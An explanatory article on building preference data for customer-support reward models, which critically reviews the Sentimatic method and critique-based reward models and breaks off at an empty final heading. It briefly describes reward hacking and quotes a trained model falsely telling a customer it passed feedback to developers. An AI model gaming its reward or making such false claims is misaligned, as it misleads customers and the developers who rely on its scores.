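# Generating preference data for dialogue reward models without public datasets

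## Reward models, preference pairs and why a company may have to make its own

A reward model is a language model that developers have adapted to score a chatbot's replies with a single number, higher for better replies. Developers use the scores to train the chatbot or to pick the best of several drafts. The reward model usually learns from comparisons in which people read two replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. Public collections contain hundreds of thousands of these comparisons, but the widely used ones cover general chat, coding and reasoning rather than customer support. A company that wants a reward model for its support chatbot therefore often has to produce its own comparisons, and paying people to make them is slow and expensive. Several companies and research groups have instead derived comparisons from cheaper sources, such as a change in the customer's mood,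 the outcome of a call, the customer's next message, an emoji, or the verdict of another language model.

### One late order, two replies

Xiao and Zhu (2026) give an example of a preference pair in *Foundations of Large Language Models*. A customer writes that an order is several days overdue and asks for an update. Reply A apologises and promises that the company is doing its best to sort things out. Reply B tells the customer that "stuff happens" and that there is no need to stress. Almost anyone would pick A. The preference pair consists of the customer's message and the two replies, with A marked as chosen and B as rejected.

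The mark is only relative. Reply A was chosen even though it doesn't tell the customer where the order is. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen reply is often not a correct answer, just better than the alternative. That is a real limitation in support work, because this pair rewards courtesy without penalising the missing tracking information. Reply A should lose to a third reply written after looking up the parcel.

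If a person whom the developers asked to judge the replies made the mark, it is a human label. In the late-order example, a language model made it, following a prompt that asked for a courteous, clear and concise answer, so the label is a synthetic preference. The chatbot that developers eventually train on such pairs is called the policy model, because in reinforcement learning a "policy" is whatever chooses the next action, which here is the next reply.

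### From pairs to a score

The standard link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model. Write *x* for the conversation so far, *y_c* for the chosen reply, *y_r* for the rejected one and *r(x, y)* for the score that the reward model gives to reply *y*. The probability that a judge prefers the chosen reply is then

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

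Suppose the reward model gives reply A a score of 1.2 and reply B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is about 73 per cent. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same result because the formula uses only the difference, so a single score means nothing by itself. Training on pairs also never compares replies from different conversations, so a reply that scores 1.2 in one conversation is not necessarily better than a reply that scores 0.8 in another.

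Training consists of lowering a loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

For the late order the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the gap between the scores grew to 3, the loss would fall to about 0.05, leaving little to learn from this pair. If somebody had marked B as chosen by mistake, the loss with the original gap would be 1.31, and training would push the two scores the wrong way. Lambert describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the reply into a single number. Developers normally train on the data only once to avoid overfitting.

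Once trained, the reward model can score replies that no person has read. In reinforcement learning, the policy model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the policy model close to its original behavior. The score only approximates what people want, so a policy model optimized heavily enough may raise it without improving the replies, a failure known as reward hacking.

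### Training without a separate reward model

Most support chatbots are instead trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to reproduce example replies. A firm with years of transcripts already has these examples. Lee and Han (2025), in *Sentimatic*, a method for generating preference pairs from support conversations, say that support systems rely on SFT because preference data is so hard to collect at scale. They object that SFT grades a reply word by word and so misses the quality of the whole. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Preference*, work from the Chinese fintech company FinVolution, write that SFT needs only good examples, whereas preference training also needs a worse reply to the same conversation. Call transcripts contain no such pairs, however many a firm has, because the human agent gave only one reply at each point.

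Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy model on pairs and skips the reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, π_ref, and compares how far training has shifted the probability of each reply away from that copy. With π for the policy model in training, the shift for a reply *y* is

$$s(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

and the loss for one pair is

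$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, s(y_c) - \beta\, s(y_r)\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with β times the shift in place of the score. The setting β controls how strongly the method keeps the policy model close to the frozen copy. If training has doubled the probability of reply A and halved that of reply B, then with β at 0.1 the expression in brackets is only 0.14, and training continues to push the two probabilities apart. In its basic form DPO gives every pair equal weight, so a slight preference counts as much as an obvious one. ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimisation, also drops the frozen copy. Lambert describes it as a pull towards the chosen reply, much like SFT, plus a small penalty on the rejected one. Gao and colleagues used both methods, DPO for its stability and ORPO because it needs little computing power.

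All these methods beyond SFT use the same preference pairs. A reward model has the advantage of being able to score new replies, while DPO and ORPO learn from a fixed set. Lambert considers the choice among DPO-style algorithms far less important than the starting model and the data.

### Why the public sets fit support badly

*RLHFlow*, a typical public mixture of preference data, draws on eight sources, none of which is a customer-support set. The mixture, which *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) uses for training, has roughly 796,000 samples. More than two fifths come from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated answers to general instructions, and another fifth from UltraInteract, a set of reasoning problems. The rest includes general helpfulness comparisons, Reddit threads and safety questions.

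Even carefully labelled public data does not cover a company's own rules. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from NVIDIA, contains over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators, with three to five people judging each. The prompts came from WildChat and ShareGPT, two collections of conversations between the public and general chatbots. About 46 per cent are general requests, and the rest cover code, science and languages other than English. The annotators could search the internet to check a fact, but they could not look up whether a particular shop refunds a parcel on day 31 or whether a front-line agent may waive a fee. Without the company's rulebook, a careful annotator may well prefer a warm reply that wrongly promises a refund to a cooler one that correctly refuses it.

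The conversations also differ in length. The HelpSteer3 comparisons have 3.5 turns of context on average. The telecom data set in *A benchmark for joint dialogue satisfaction, emotion recognition, and emotion state transition* (2026) contains 90,000 customer-service conversations with a mean of 13.78 turns, and the customer-service calls that Gao and colleagues worked with averaged 6.3. These figures are only roughly comparable because papers count turns differently, and one turn in the FinVolution notation seems to cover a message from each side. Even so, the customer-service conversations are clearly longer. A reply is bad if it repeats a question from six turns earlier, but a reward model can learn this only from pairs that include those six turns. Gao and colleagues add that earlier automatic methods for making pairs left out the dialogue history.

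According to Lambert, preference data works best when the replies come from the model being trained or a closely related one, since models phrase their replies differently. The replies in HelpSteer3 came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. A company that uses it to train a different model in 2026 gets comparisons between kinds of replies that its own chatbot may never produce.

Some public preference datasets are licensed for commercial use. HelpSteer3 and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, which has 128,287 comparisons by people who wrote the prompts themselves, both carry the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which allows commercial use with attribution. But Wang and colleagues warn that OpenAI's terms can limit the commercial use of datasets with GPT-4 labels. The Services Agreement that OpenAI issued in May 2025 forbids customers to use output to develop models "that compete with OpenAI's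 products and services", apart from a "Permitted Exception", and OpenAI's *Business terms* contain the same ban. A telephone company would need its lawyers to judge whether its support bot competes with OpenAI. Making its own synthetic preference data would not avoid the ban, which covers labels that the company generates with OpenAI's models as well as labels that it downloads.

Some conversation sets have stricter terms. The licence for LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations without preference labels, bars users from passing the data to any third party. LMSYS can also demand deletion or end the licence at any time, for any reason or none, which makes it risky for a company to build a product on the data.

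A company can hire annotators, but Lambert puts the cost of doing this well at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and considers a contract of about $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks, a small one. The company ends up discarding much of the early data from such a contract. For customer support, Zhu, Dou and colleagues mention in passing in *Evaluating, Synthesizing, and Enhancing for Customer Support Conversation* that real service conversations are hard to obtain, let alone annotate. These conversations are full of names, phone numbers and account details, so a company has good reasons not to send them to outside annotators.

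### Three meanings of "without public datasets"

Lee and Han describe their aim as collecting preference data "without relying on public datasets", and the phrase can mean at least three things.

In its weakest sense, "without public datasets" means that there are no public preference labels, though the conversations themselves may be public. Lee and Han's work fits this sense. They start with TWEETSUMM, a published set of exchanges between companies and unhappy customers on Twitter, and their method adds the preference labels it lacks.

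A stricter reading of "without public datasets" also excludes public conversations, so all the data comes from the company's own records. Gao and colleagues worked this way, using 15,596 customer-service sessions and 7,140 marketing sessions, each with a recorded outcome.

In the strictest case, a company has no conversation logs to use, perhaps because its chatbot has not launched or because privacy rules block access to them. A language model then has to invent the conversations. Gao and colleagues also built a set of this kind, in which one model played both agent and customer in 2,943 marketing dialogues. Even that set depended on private records, because its mix of topics and success rate followed those of the real business.

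Expanding a small labelled set is a different task. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) generates new training pairs from 1,000 existing ones at very low cost, but someone has to label those 1,000 first. The documented methods for support and other private dialogue differ in which of the three conditions they meet, and a method that works on public Twitter threads may be of little use to a firm with nothing to start from.

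### The common pipeline

The methods differ, but they follow much the same steps. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of emotional-support chat, is a useful reference point because it still used paid human judges.

1. The developers find conversations and cut each one at a point where the agent is about to speak. One long conversation can yield many such points, which stretches the data but also lets a few long complaints dominate it. The examples in the emotional-support study averaged 12.42 turns.

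2. They obtain at least two candidate replies for each point. The emotional-support study had GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2 all answer from the same context. Other options are to sample several replies from the policy model, or to keep the human agent's real reply and borrow a rival from a similar conversation.

3. A scorer rates or compares the candidates. In the emotional-support study the scorer was a panel of three annotators who voted on each pair, so 2,800 pairs took some 8,400 judgements. The cheaper methods put a model or a formula here, and feed it a proxy signal, meaning something observable that stands in for the quality of the reply. Some of these scorers write a critique along with the number.

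4. A rule turns scores into pairs. For UltraFeedback, developers paired the top-rated reply with a random lower-rated one. Wang and colleagues threw out items on which even the three closest annotators differed by more than two points, on a scale from −3 to 3, and left ties out of the training. A stricter rule gives cleaner pairs and fewer of them.

5. The pairs train a reward model, or they train the policy model directly through DPO or ORPO.

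6. Somebody checks the result against people. One way is to gather human labels for a sample of the same pairs and count how often the synthetic preferences agree. Another is to have people compare the new chatbot's replies with the old one's, which is closer to what the company cares about but cannot separate a bad scorer from bad training.

The sixth step is the easiest to skimp on. Human labels are imperfect. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement between annotators (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but they measured it after removing outlying votes and contested items. Collecting even a few hundred labels also brings back the expense that generating the data was meant to avoid. Many developers instead prompt a language model, called a judge model, to compare the replies, but then they don't know whether customers would agree with it.

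## Sentimatic, which labels replies by the change in customer sentiment

Sentimatic uses the change in the customer's mood as a proxy for the quality of the agent's reply. A reply counts as good if the customer sounds happier after it than before, and bad if the customer sounds unhappier. Lee and Han chose this over the usual approach of giving a language model a list of criteria because they consider the criteria for a good support reply too ambiguous. Nobody has to judge the replies, and a firm with transcripts could in principle run the method on its own records.

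### Cutting tweets into labelled replies

Lee and Han used *TWEETSUMM*, a public dataset that Feigenblat, Gunasekara and colleagues (2021) built for research on summarising support chats. Feigenblat and colleagues sampled its 1,100 dialogues from a much larger public collection of support tweets and released the set under the CDLA-Sharing data licence. Each dialogue has 6 to 20 messages between one customer and one agent.

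Lee and Han split the dialogues into segments, each with a customer message, the agent's reply and the customer's next message. They say they focused on initial responses, but they must have included later replies too, since 879 training dialogues yielded 2,659 labelled replies, about three each. If a reply solves the problem and the customer leaves without writing again, that reply gets no label because there is no next message to score.

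GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 3 each score the sentiment of the customer's messages before and after the reply. Sentimatic averages the scores for each message to get *s₁* (before) and *s₂* (after). Lee and Han treat a score of exactly 0 as a failure to detect sentiment and leave it out of the average. The reply's label is the sign of *s₂ − s₁*.

Leaving zero scores out of the average can change a reply's label. Suppose GPT-4 scores the customer's first message −0.6, the other two models score it 0, and all three score the second message −0.3. The average rises from −0.6 to −0.3 without the zeros, so the reply is labeled good, but it falls from −0.2 to −0.3 with them, so the reply is labeled bad.

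The prompt in the paper's appendix uses a different procedure, in which the model sees all three messages at once and rates the change in sentiment directly with a single number between −2 and 2. A zero would then be a valid answer meaning that the mood stayed the same, not a failure. The model would also see the agent's reply, so a courteous reply might raise the score even if the customer's words barely changed. It isn't clear which of the two procedures produced the labels.

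Whichever it was, the training split came out as 1,530 positive replies and 1,129 negative ones. A positive label is a weaker achievement than it sounds. Suppose the customer with the late order writes "Five days late and nobody answers", which scores −0.8. The agent apologises and promises to look into it. The customer writes back "Fine, but I still have no parcel", which scores −0.2. The change is

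$$s_2 - s_1 = -0.2 - (-0.8) = +0.6,$$

so the apology joins the positive set, although the customer is still unhappy and the parcel is still missing. Now take a customer who asks cheerfully, at +0.3, for a refund on day 31. The agent correctly explains that the limit is 30 days, and the customer answers "Oh, that's a shame", at −0.1. The change is −0.4, and the correct answer joins the negative set. Since only the sign matters, a rise of 0.05 also counts for as much as a rise of 1.5.

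### Two models that answer the same customer

To turn these single replies into preference pairs, Lee and Han fine-tune one language model on the positive replies and another on the negative ones, giving both the same instruction to write the agent's reply. Both models generate replies to the 357 customer messages in the test split. Each pair uses the positive model's reply as the chosen one and the negative model's as the rejected one. To get several replies per message, they repeat this step with beam search, which tracks the most probable sequences, and with top-k and top-p sampling, which pick each next word at random from a shortlist of likely ones.

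The negative model was trained on replies from real support agents after which the customer sounded worse, so the replies themselves were not necessarily bad.

A filter then removes replies that stray too far from the conversation. It compares each generated reply with the human agent's original reply by means of BERTScore, a similarity measure that Zhang, Kishore and colleagues introduced in *BERTScore* (2019). A language model turns every token (a word or part of one) into a vector that depends on the words around it. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Each token is then paired with its closest match in the other text. With **a**ᵢ for the token vectors of the agent's original reply *a*, **y**ⱼ for those of the generated reply *y*, and all vectors scaled to length 1, the measure is

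$$R = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,\mathbf{a}_i^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\,\mathbf{a}_i^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Recall, *R*, is low if the generated reply leaves out something the agent said, and precision, *P*, is low if it adds something the agent didn't say. If the agent's original reply has three tokens with best matches of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, recall is 0.80. If the generated reply has two tokens with best matches of 0.9 and 0.8, precision is 0.85, and the combined score *F* is about 0.82.

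The formula printed in *Sentimatic* instead compares each token with the one in the same position in the other reply. If the formula were applied literally, an extra "Hi" at the start of an otherwise identical reply would misalign every token after it. The notation is probably just loose, and the software may well have computed the standard version.

### Thresholds that do not match the results

Lee and Han set a minimum BERTScore, α, and a second threshold, β, on the difference between the chosen and rejected replies. They kept β at 0.2 and tried three values of α.

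| α | Pairs kept | Mean score, chosen | Mean score, rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 1,174 | 0.825 | 0.729 | 0.096 |
| 0.80 | 952 | 0.834 | 0.762 | 0.072 (printed as 0.064) |
| 0.82 | 707 | 0.841 | 0.730 | 0.111 |

They used the 1,174 pairs from the loosest setting, a little over three for each test message. These pairs differ by 0.096 on average, which is impossible if every pair had to differ by at least 0.2, so the description and the numbers can't both be right. Perhaps β was a maximum, or the software applied it to some other quantity. The rejected replies average less than 0.78, so α can only have applied to the chosen ones.

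The paper also repeats these figures, identical to the last decimal, for each of the three sampling methods. Two of the methods involve chance, and beam search works quite differently from both, so they are unlikely to have each produced exactly 1,174, 952 and 707 pairs. The figures may describe all three methods pooled, or somebody may have copied one set into the other rows. Either way, the table can't show whether the choice of sampling method matters.

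The absolute level of α is hard to interpret too. Zhang and colleagues found that raw scores fall in a much narrower band than the theoretical range of −1 to 1, and suggest rescaling them against randomly matched sentences. Lee and Han don't name the model that produced their vectors or mention rescaling, so a score of 0.78 could mean a close match or a rather loose one.

A more basic problem is that the filter selects for similarity to the original agent's reply, so a generated reply that improved on it could fall below the threshold for being different. The sentiment scores had marked the original reply as negative for 146 of the 357 test messages, or about two fifths. For those messages, a chosen reply passed the filter by resembling one that the first half of the pipeline had classed as a failure.

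### Angry customers tend to calm down anyway

Using a change as the label also brings in regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. People often write to a company at their angriest moment, and a language model's reading of a single tweet is noisy. Both push the next score back towards the average, whatever the agent says. If scores before and after a reply have the same mean μ and the same spread, and their correlation is ρ, the best straight-line prediction of the change is

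$$E[s_2 - s_1 \mid s_1] = (1-\rho)(\mu - s_1).$$

If customer sentiment has a mean of −0.2 and a correlation of 0.4 before and after a reply, a customer who starts at −0.8 should rise by 0.36 on average, and one who starts at +0.3 should fall by 0.30. An average reply would usually get a positive label with the first customer and a negative one with the second.

Human ratings of similar conversations show this pattern. In *EmoTwiCS*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2023) had annotators rate the mood of customers in Dutch support dialogues on Twitter from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). They compared the first and last customer turns of 1,624 emotional conversations. About 68 per cent of those that began at 1 ended higher, but only 15.6 per cent ended at 4 or 5. Nearly half of those that began at 4 ended at 3 or below. Some of the angry customers surely got real help, but a rating that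 starts at 1 cannot fall. The figures cover whole conversations, whereas Lee and Han score one reply at a time. Even so, a rule based only on the sign of the change would approve most of the replies to the angriest customers and reject close to half of those to mildly pleased ones.

The two halves of the Sentimatic data therefore probably differ in their customers as well as in their replies. Labat and colleagues found that agents offered to continue in private especially after anger, annoyance or disappointment, and answered joy or gratitude mostly with cheerfulness. If the positive half consists mostly of angry customers, it will also contain many offers to continue in private, even if those offers don't improve anyone's mood. The fine-tuned models see the customer's message and could learn to adjust for the customer's starting mood, but each has only 1,100 to 1,600 examples to learn from.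 A safer label would compare each change in sentiment with the usual change for customers who started at the same score.

### Courtesy without a solution

A conversation in TWEETSUMM illustrates what the label rewards. A passenger tweets that the cabin of a plane smells awful. The agent sends four replies, each with an apology, and in the last one hopes that the maintenance crew can fix the smell soon. The passenger answers, "Appreciate it. Thank you!", although nobody has reported that the smell is gone. The fourth reply would almost certainly get a positive label. The agent then writes that the passenger is most welcome. The next customer message is a complaint about losing two seats in a rebooking, so this polite reply would probably get a negative label for a problem it didn't cause.

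Cutting the dialogues into single exchanges makes this worse, because support agents rarely solve anything in their first message. Feigenblat and colleagues used word overlap to estimate which messages people drew on when they summarised the TWEETSUMM dialogues. The agent's part of the summary drew mainly on the first agent message in only about 12 per cent of cases, whereas the customer's part drew mainly on the first customer message in 75 per cent. Agents typically open with a greeting, some sympathy and a question. A mood score taken right after that opening can measure how the customer reacted to it, but can hardly measure whether the company fixed the fault.

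Lee and Han trained T5, a small language model, on the Sentimatic pairs with ORPO and printed some of its replies beside those of a T5 trained with SFT alone. Only one customer message appears with replies from both models. In it, a Spotify user writes that the "Create similar playlist" function has stopped working and gives the device and the exact software version. The SFT model generated an apology and a question about whether the user had tried restarting the MacBook. The Sentimatic model generated thanks for getting back in touch, a request for more detail about the problem and an offer to help in any way possible. Lee and Han consider the second reply better because it engages with the problem. But the user had already described the problem, and the restart, though routine, is the only concrete step in either reply.

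In another example, an Apple customer doesn't understand a request to "DM" an iPhone, meaning to send a direct message about it. The Sentimatic model answers "Understood" and asks for a full name, email address and postcode. Lee and Han praise this as proactive information gathering, though it leaves the customer's question unanswered. A third customer complains angrily to the telecoms company Airtel about weeks of trouble, and the model replies that it has passed the feedback to "our Developers", signing off with the initials JB. This is false, because the model has no connection to any developers, but the reply is calm and polite, and a customer might well sound less angry right after reading it.

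### The verdict of three judge models

Lee and Han had three judge models compare the two T5 models on contextual relevance, problem-solving and the handling of negative emotions. They collected no human ratings. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each T5 model won, and the rest were draws.

| Judge model | Criterion | ORPO on Sentimatic pairs | SFT only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Contextual relevance | 67.72 | 7.35 |
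| GPT-4o | Problem-solving | 48.29 | 9.45 |
| GPT-4o | Negative emotions | 50.39 | 15.49 |
| ChatGPT | Contextual relevance | 66.93 | 18.64 |
| ChatGPT | Problem-solving | 62.99 | 17.59 |
| ChatGPT | Negative emotions | 64.30 | 18.90 |
| GPT-o3 | Contextual relevance | 52.49 | 43.83 |
| GPT-o3 | Problem-solving | 46.98 | 46.98 |
| GPT-o3 | Negative emotions | 81.63 | 13.12 |

Lee and Han write that their model won on every criterion under every judge, but GPT-o3 rated the two models equal on problem-solving. The same judge gave the Sentimatic model its largest win on negative emotions. These results would make sense if the training had improved the manner of the replies without changing their usefulness. But GPT-4o and ChatGPT rated the Sentimatic model better at problem-solving, so the table doesn't settle whether the replies also became more useful.

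All eighteen percentages fit a total of 381 comparisons, which the paper doesn't state. With that total, GPT-o3 rated the Sentimatic model better on contextual relevance in 200 comparisons and worse in 167. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large slightly less than 10% of the time. The other wins are far too large to be due to chance.

They could still have causes other than sentiment. The prompt template always lists the Sentimatic reply first, so any bias in a judge towards the first answer would have favoured that reply. Running each comparison in both orders would have revealed such a bias. It is also unclear which customer messages the judges saw. The training pairs came from the test split, so if the evaluation reused those messages, the ORPO model had already been trained on them.

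The comparison also lacks a control. The ORPO model trained on more than a thousand generated pairs that the SFT model never saw, and ORPO works partly by imitating the chosen replies. Plain SFT on the chosen replies, or ORPO on pairs built from a random split of the training replies, might have brought much of the same gain. Testing the random split would have isolated what the sentiment labels contribute.

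Lee and Han defend using judge models by citing earlier research in which GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time. That research did not test whether Twitter customers prefer these replies. Lee and Han acknowledge that their sentiment scores may be biased, that the data is mostly Twitter complaints, and that they have yet to make a comparison with human feedback.

### How well sentiment tracks satisfaction

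There is decent evidence that customers' moods partly reflect the service they receive. In *Mining the Minds of Customers from Online Chat Logs*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2015) examined more than 170,000 support chats and found that sentiment was the best predictor of satisfaction, ahead of chat length, time of day and response time. Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021) studied chatbots outside customer support in *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*. They graded the chatbots by the predicted sentiment of the user's next message, which worked better than the existing automatic measures.

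A more recent comparison, Potteiger's *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), is less favourable to sentiment labels. GPT-5.4 read 70,450 support conversations from a fundraising platform, once for the customer's tone and once for an overall estimate of satisfaction. About 3,900 of the customers had left a rating from 1 to 5. Tone correlated with these ratings at 0.36 and the satisfaction estimate at 0.47. Among customers who left ratings, 29 per cent of those whose tone was marked negative had given a low rating, compared with 51 per cent of those with a low satisfaction estimate. Some customers stayed civil and then gave a 1, including one who had been charged twice and called the experience "a definite run around". Potteiger works for Dimension Labs, whose platform produced the annotations. Tone was also at some disadvantage because it had only three levels, while satisfaction had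 five. Still, the satisfaction estimate needs no more data than the tone label, and a firm could build preference pairs from it just as easily.

Customer satisfaction also doesn't always track whether the problem was solved. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba that compared chats an AI system handled alone with similar chats handled by people. Customers rated the AI chats 0.858 points lower on a five-point scale, but were no more likely to come back about the same issue within a week. When the system handed a frustrated customer to a human agent, however, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose by 6 percentage points. Preference data labeled by sentiment could therefore be right about outcomes in one kind of chat and wrong in another.

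All these studies measured sentiment or satisfaction at only one point. None tested whether the change in sentiment across a single reply, which Sentimatic uses as its label, predicts what customers prefer.

### Sentiment as a training signal elsewhere

Rewarding a chatbot for the user's mood is older than Sentimatic, but earlier researchers often gave mood a smaller role. *Sentimatic* makes it the whole label, whereas *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems* (2018) added it to a reward for completing the task. Success earned 20 points and failure cost 10. On other turns where the user showed some feeling, the reward was

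$$-5P_{\text{neg}} - P_{\text{neu}} + 10P_{\text{pos}},$$

where the three terms are the probabilities that the user sounded negative, neutral or positive. Even this mixture leaves room for reward hacking. Three delighted turns followed by a failure add up to 20 points, as many as an immediate success.

In *HappyBot* (2019), Shin, Xu and colleagues trained a model to predict how a user would feel about a reply and used the prediction as the reward. People rated the resulting chatbot above the alternatives for empathy, relevance and fluency. Sentimatic lacks this kind of evidence. The closest precedent for Sentimatic's label is a reward in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) for conversations whose most positive moment comes after their most negative one. A follow-up, *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning*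 (2020), reports that user sentiment correlated with upvotes and downvotes, but gives sentiment a weight of only 0.10 in the combined reward.

Since Lee and Han's paper, no published work appears to have trained a support chatbot on sentiment change in real customer logs. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a similar approach for software development. It scores the sentiment in developers' messages to an AI system and proposes fine-tuning on the happiest and unhappiest conversations. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) accounts for the user's starting mood by generating several replies to the same conversation and rewarding each according to how much better the user feels after it than after the others. Because the user's starting mood is the same for every reply, regression to the mean can't favour one over another. However, the users in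 that experiment were simulated, and real logs record the customer's reaction to only one reply.

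## Scorers that write a critique beside the score

A Sentimatic label is based on a change in sentiment and comes with no explanation. Lee and Han try to supply one by training a small language model to score a support reply and write what they call a textual critique alongside the score, but the text it writes isn't a critique. A real critique would help developers, who can't tell from a score alone whether a reply lost points for its tone or for a wrong refund date. Other researchers have built reward models around real critiques and found that a model often picks the better reply for a bad reason.

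### A critique that is really a forecast

Lee and Han built their scorer on LaMini-Flan-T5, in versions with 77 million and 783 million parameters. They filled a template with the change in the customer's sentiment and the customer's actual next message, then trained the model to generate the resulting text. For the customer with the late order, the target would contain the score +0.6 and the words "Fine, but I still have no parcel". The model's text is therefore a forecast of what the customer will write next, not an assessment of the agent's reply.

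A good forecast, such as "I still have no parcel", can hint at what the reply lacked. But a customer who doesn't know the refund rules won't notice that the agent has misquoted them, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't reveal that mistake.

Lee and Han describe the training examples as the template text plus the customer's first message, and don't mention the agent's reply. If the reply was missing from the input, the model would give every reply to that customer the same score. Perhaps the description is incomplete.

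After SFT, they sampled more outputs from the model, paired higher-BERTScore outputs with lower-BERTScore ones, and trained the model again with ORPO on the 2,852 pairs. BLEU and ROUGE-1 in the table measure how many words the generated text shares with the real text.

| Parameters | Training | Squared error of the score | BLEU | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 million | SFT | 0.63 | 32.70 | 0.46 |
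| 77 million | SFT, then ORPO | 0.55 | 28.62 | 0.52 |
| 783 million | SFT | 0.45 | 32.92 | 0.48 |
| 783 million | SFT, then ORPO | 0.44 | 32.48 | 0.46 |

At the smaller size, ORPO improved the scores, but the two measures of the text moved in opposite directions. At the larger size, it made almost no difference to the scores, and the text got slightly worse. A squared error of 0.44 means a typical error of about 0.66, on a scale that runs from −2 to 2 in the prompt that Lee and Han print. That is larger than the late-order customer's whole change of mood, which was 0.6. Lee and Han don't report how much the real scores vary, so we can't tell whether the model beats always guessing the average. A BLEU above 30 is surprisingly high for predicting a stranger's next tweet, and the template's fixed wording may account for much of it.

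They did not test whether the scores agree with human judgements or can train a useful reward model. They trained their own chatbot on the pairs that the positive and negative models generated, without using this scorer. Forecasting a customer's reaction is different from writing a critique, though it may still be a workable basis for a score. Other researchers have based scores on the likelihood of imagined reactions.

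### A useful critique and an empty one

Suppose a customer writes that a parcel is five days late, that the tracking page hasn't changed since Monday, and that the parcel is a present for Friday. The agent replies:

> I'm so sorry for the delay! Parcels usually start moving again within a day or two, so please keep an eye on the tracking page. Is there anything else I can help you with today?

Here is a useful critique of that reply:

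> The reply sends the customer back to the tracking page, which the customer has just said is stuck. It ignores the Friday deadline and offers neither a search for the parcel nor a replacement. Nothing in the conversation supports "a day or two".

And here is an empty one:

> The reply is polite, clear and empathetic. It addresses the customer's concern in a professional manner, although it could be slightly more detailed.

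Anyone can check each sentence of the useful critique against the conversation, and an agent could use it to write a better reply. The empty critique would fit thousands of replies, including some excellent ones. It is also slightly wrong, since the reply doesn't address the customer's concern, but it is so vague that a reader could easily overlook the error.

### Critique first, then a score

In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) started with 5,000 human-labeled preference pairs. They asked a language model to write a short critique of each reply, covering helpfulness and correctness. The language model received one reply at a time, without the annotator's preference. They then attached each critique to its reply and trained a reward model to give the combined text a single score.

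Write *k_c* for the critique of the chosen reply and *k_r* for the critique of the rejected one. The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss with two changes:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c, k_c) - r(x, y_r, k_r) - m\big).$$

The reward model now takes the critiques as input, and a margin *m* widens the required gap between the two scores when the annotator had a clear preference. If the scores differ by 1.0 and the margin is 0.5, the loss is about 0.47 instead of 0.31, so training pushes the scores further apart.

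Good critiques helped a lot when the reward model started from a base model, one not yet trained on instructions or preferences. Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, by 16 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 14 for a 35-billion-parameter one. Poor critiques from the small LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered the 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 60 to 39 per cent.

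An example in the paper's appendix suggests why the critic matters. Asked to assess a list of uses for a paperclip, GPT-4 Turbo pointed out missing ones, such as pressing the reset button inside a pinhole. LLaMA2-7B-Chat suggested adding more creative ideas but didn't name any. In an early trial, Ye and colleagues also used a small number of human-written critiques, which worked slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo's.

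The paper reports that, with the 35-billion-parameter model, 5,000 pairs with critiques from Command R+, a large Cohere model, worked about as well as 90,000 pairs without critiques. With critiques from two weaker models, 5,000 pairs matched about 62,000 plain pairs. With GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, they beat 200,000, which is the basis for the paper's claim that one pair with good critiques is as useful as 40 ordinary pairs. The advantage from Command R+'s critiques shrank as the training set grew and was almost gone at 200,000 pairs.

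A support team should discount these figures for three reasons. First, Ye and colleagues also attached critiques to the test replies, written by the same model as in training. Part of the gain therefore comes from having GPT-4 Turbo read every reply at scoring time, which a company would have to keep paying for. Second, the part of RewardBench closest to support is ordinary chat, where the 35-billion-parameter model with GPT-4 Turbo critiques was right only 38 per cent of the time, worse than chance. Training on more pairs raised this to 91 per cent. Third, critiques mostly lowered accuracy when the reward model started from Command R, which already had a lot of preference training. Most companies today would start from a similarly tuned model.

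Ye and colleagues did not train a chatbot with any of these reward models. They also used the critiques in addition to human labels, which a company without preference data doesn't have.

### Critiques without human labels

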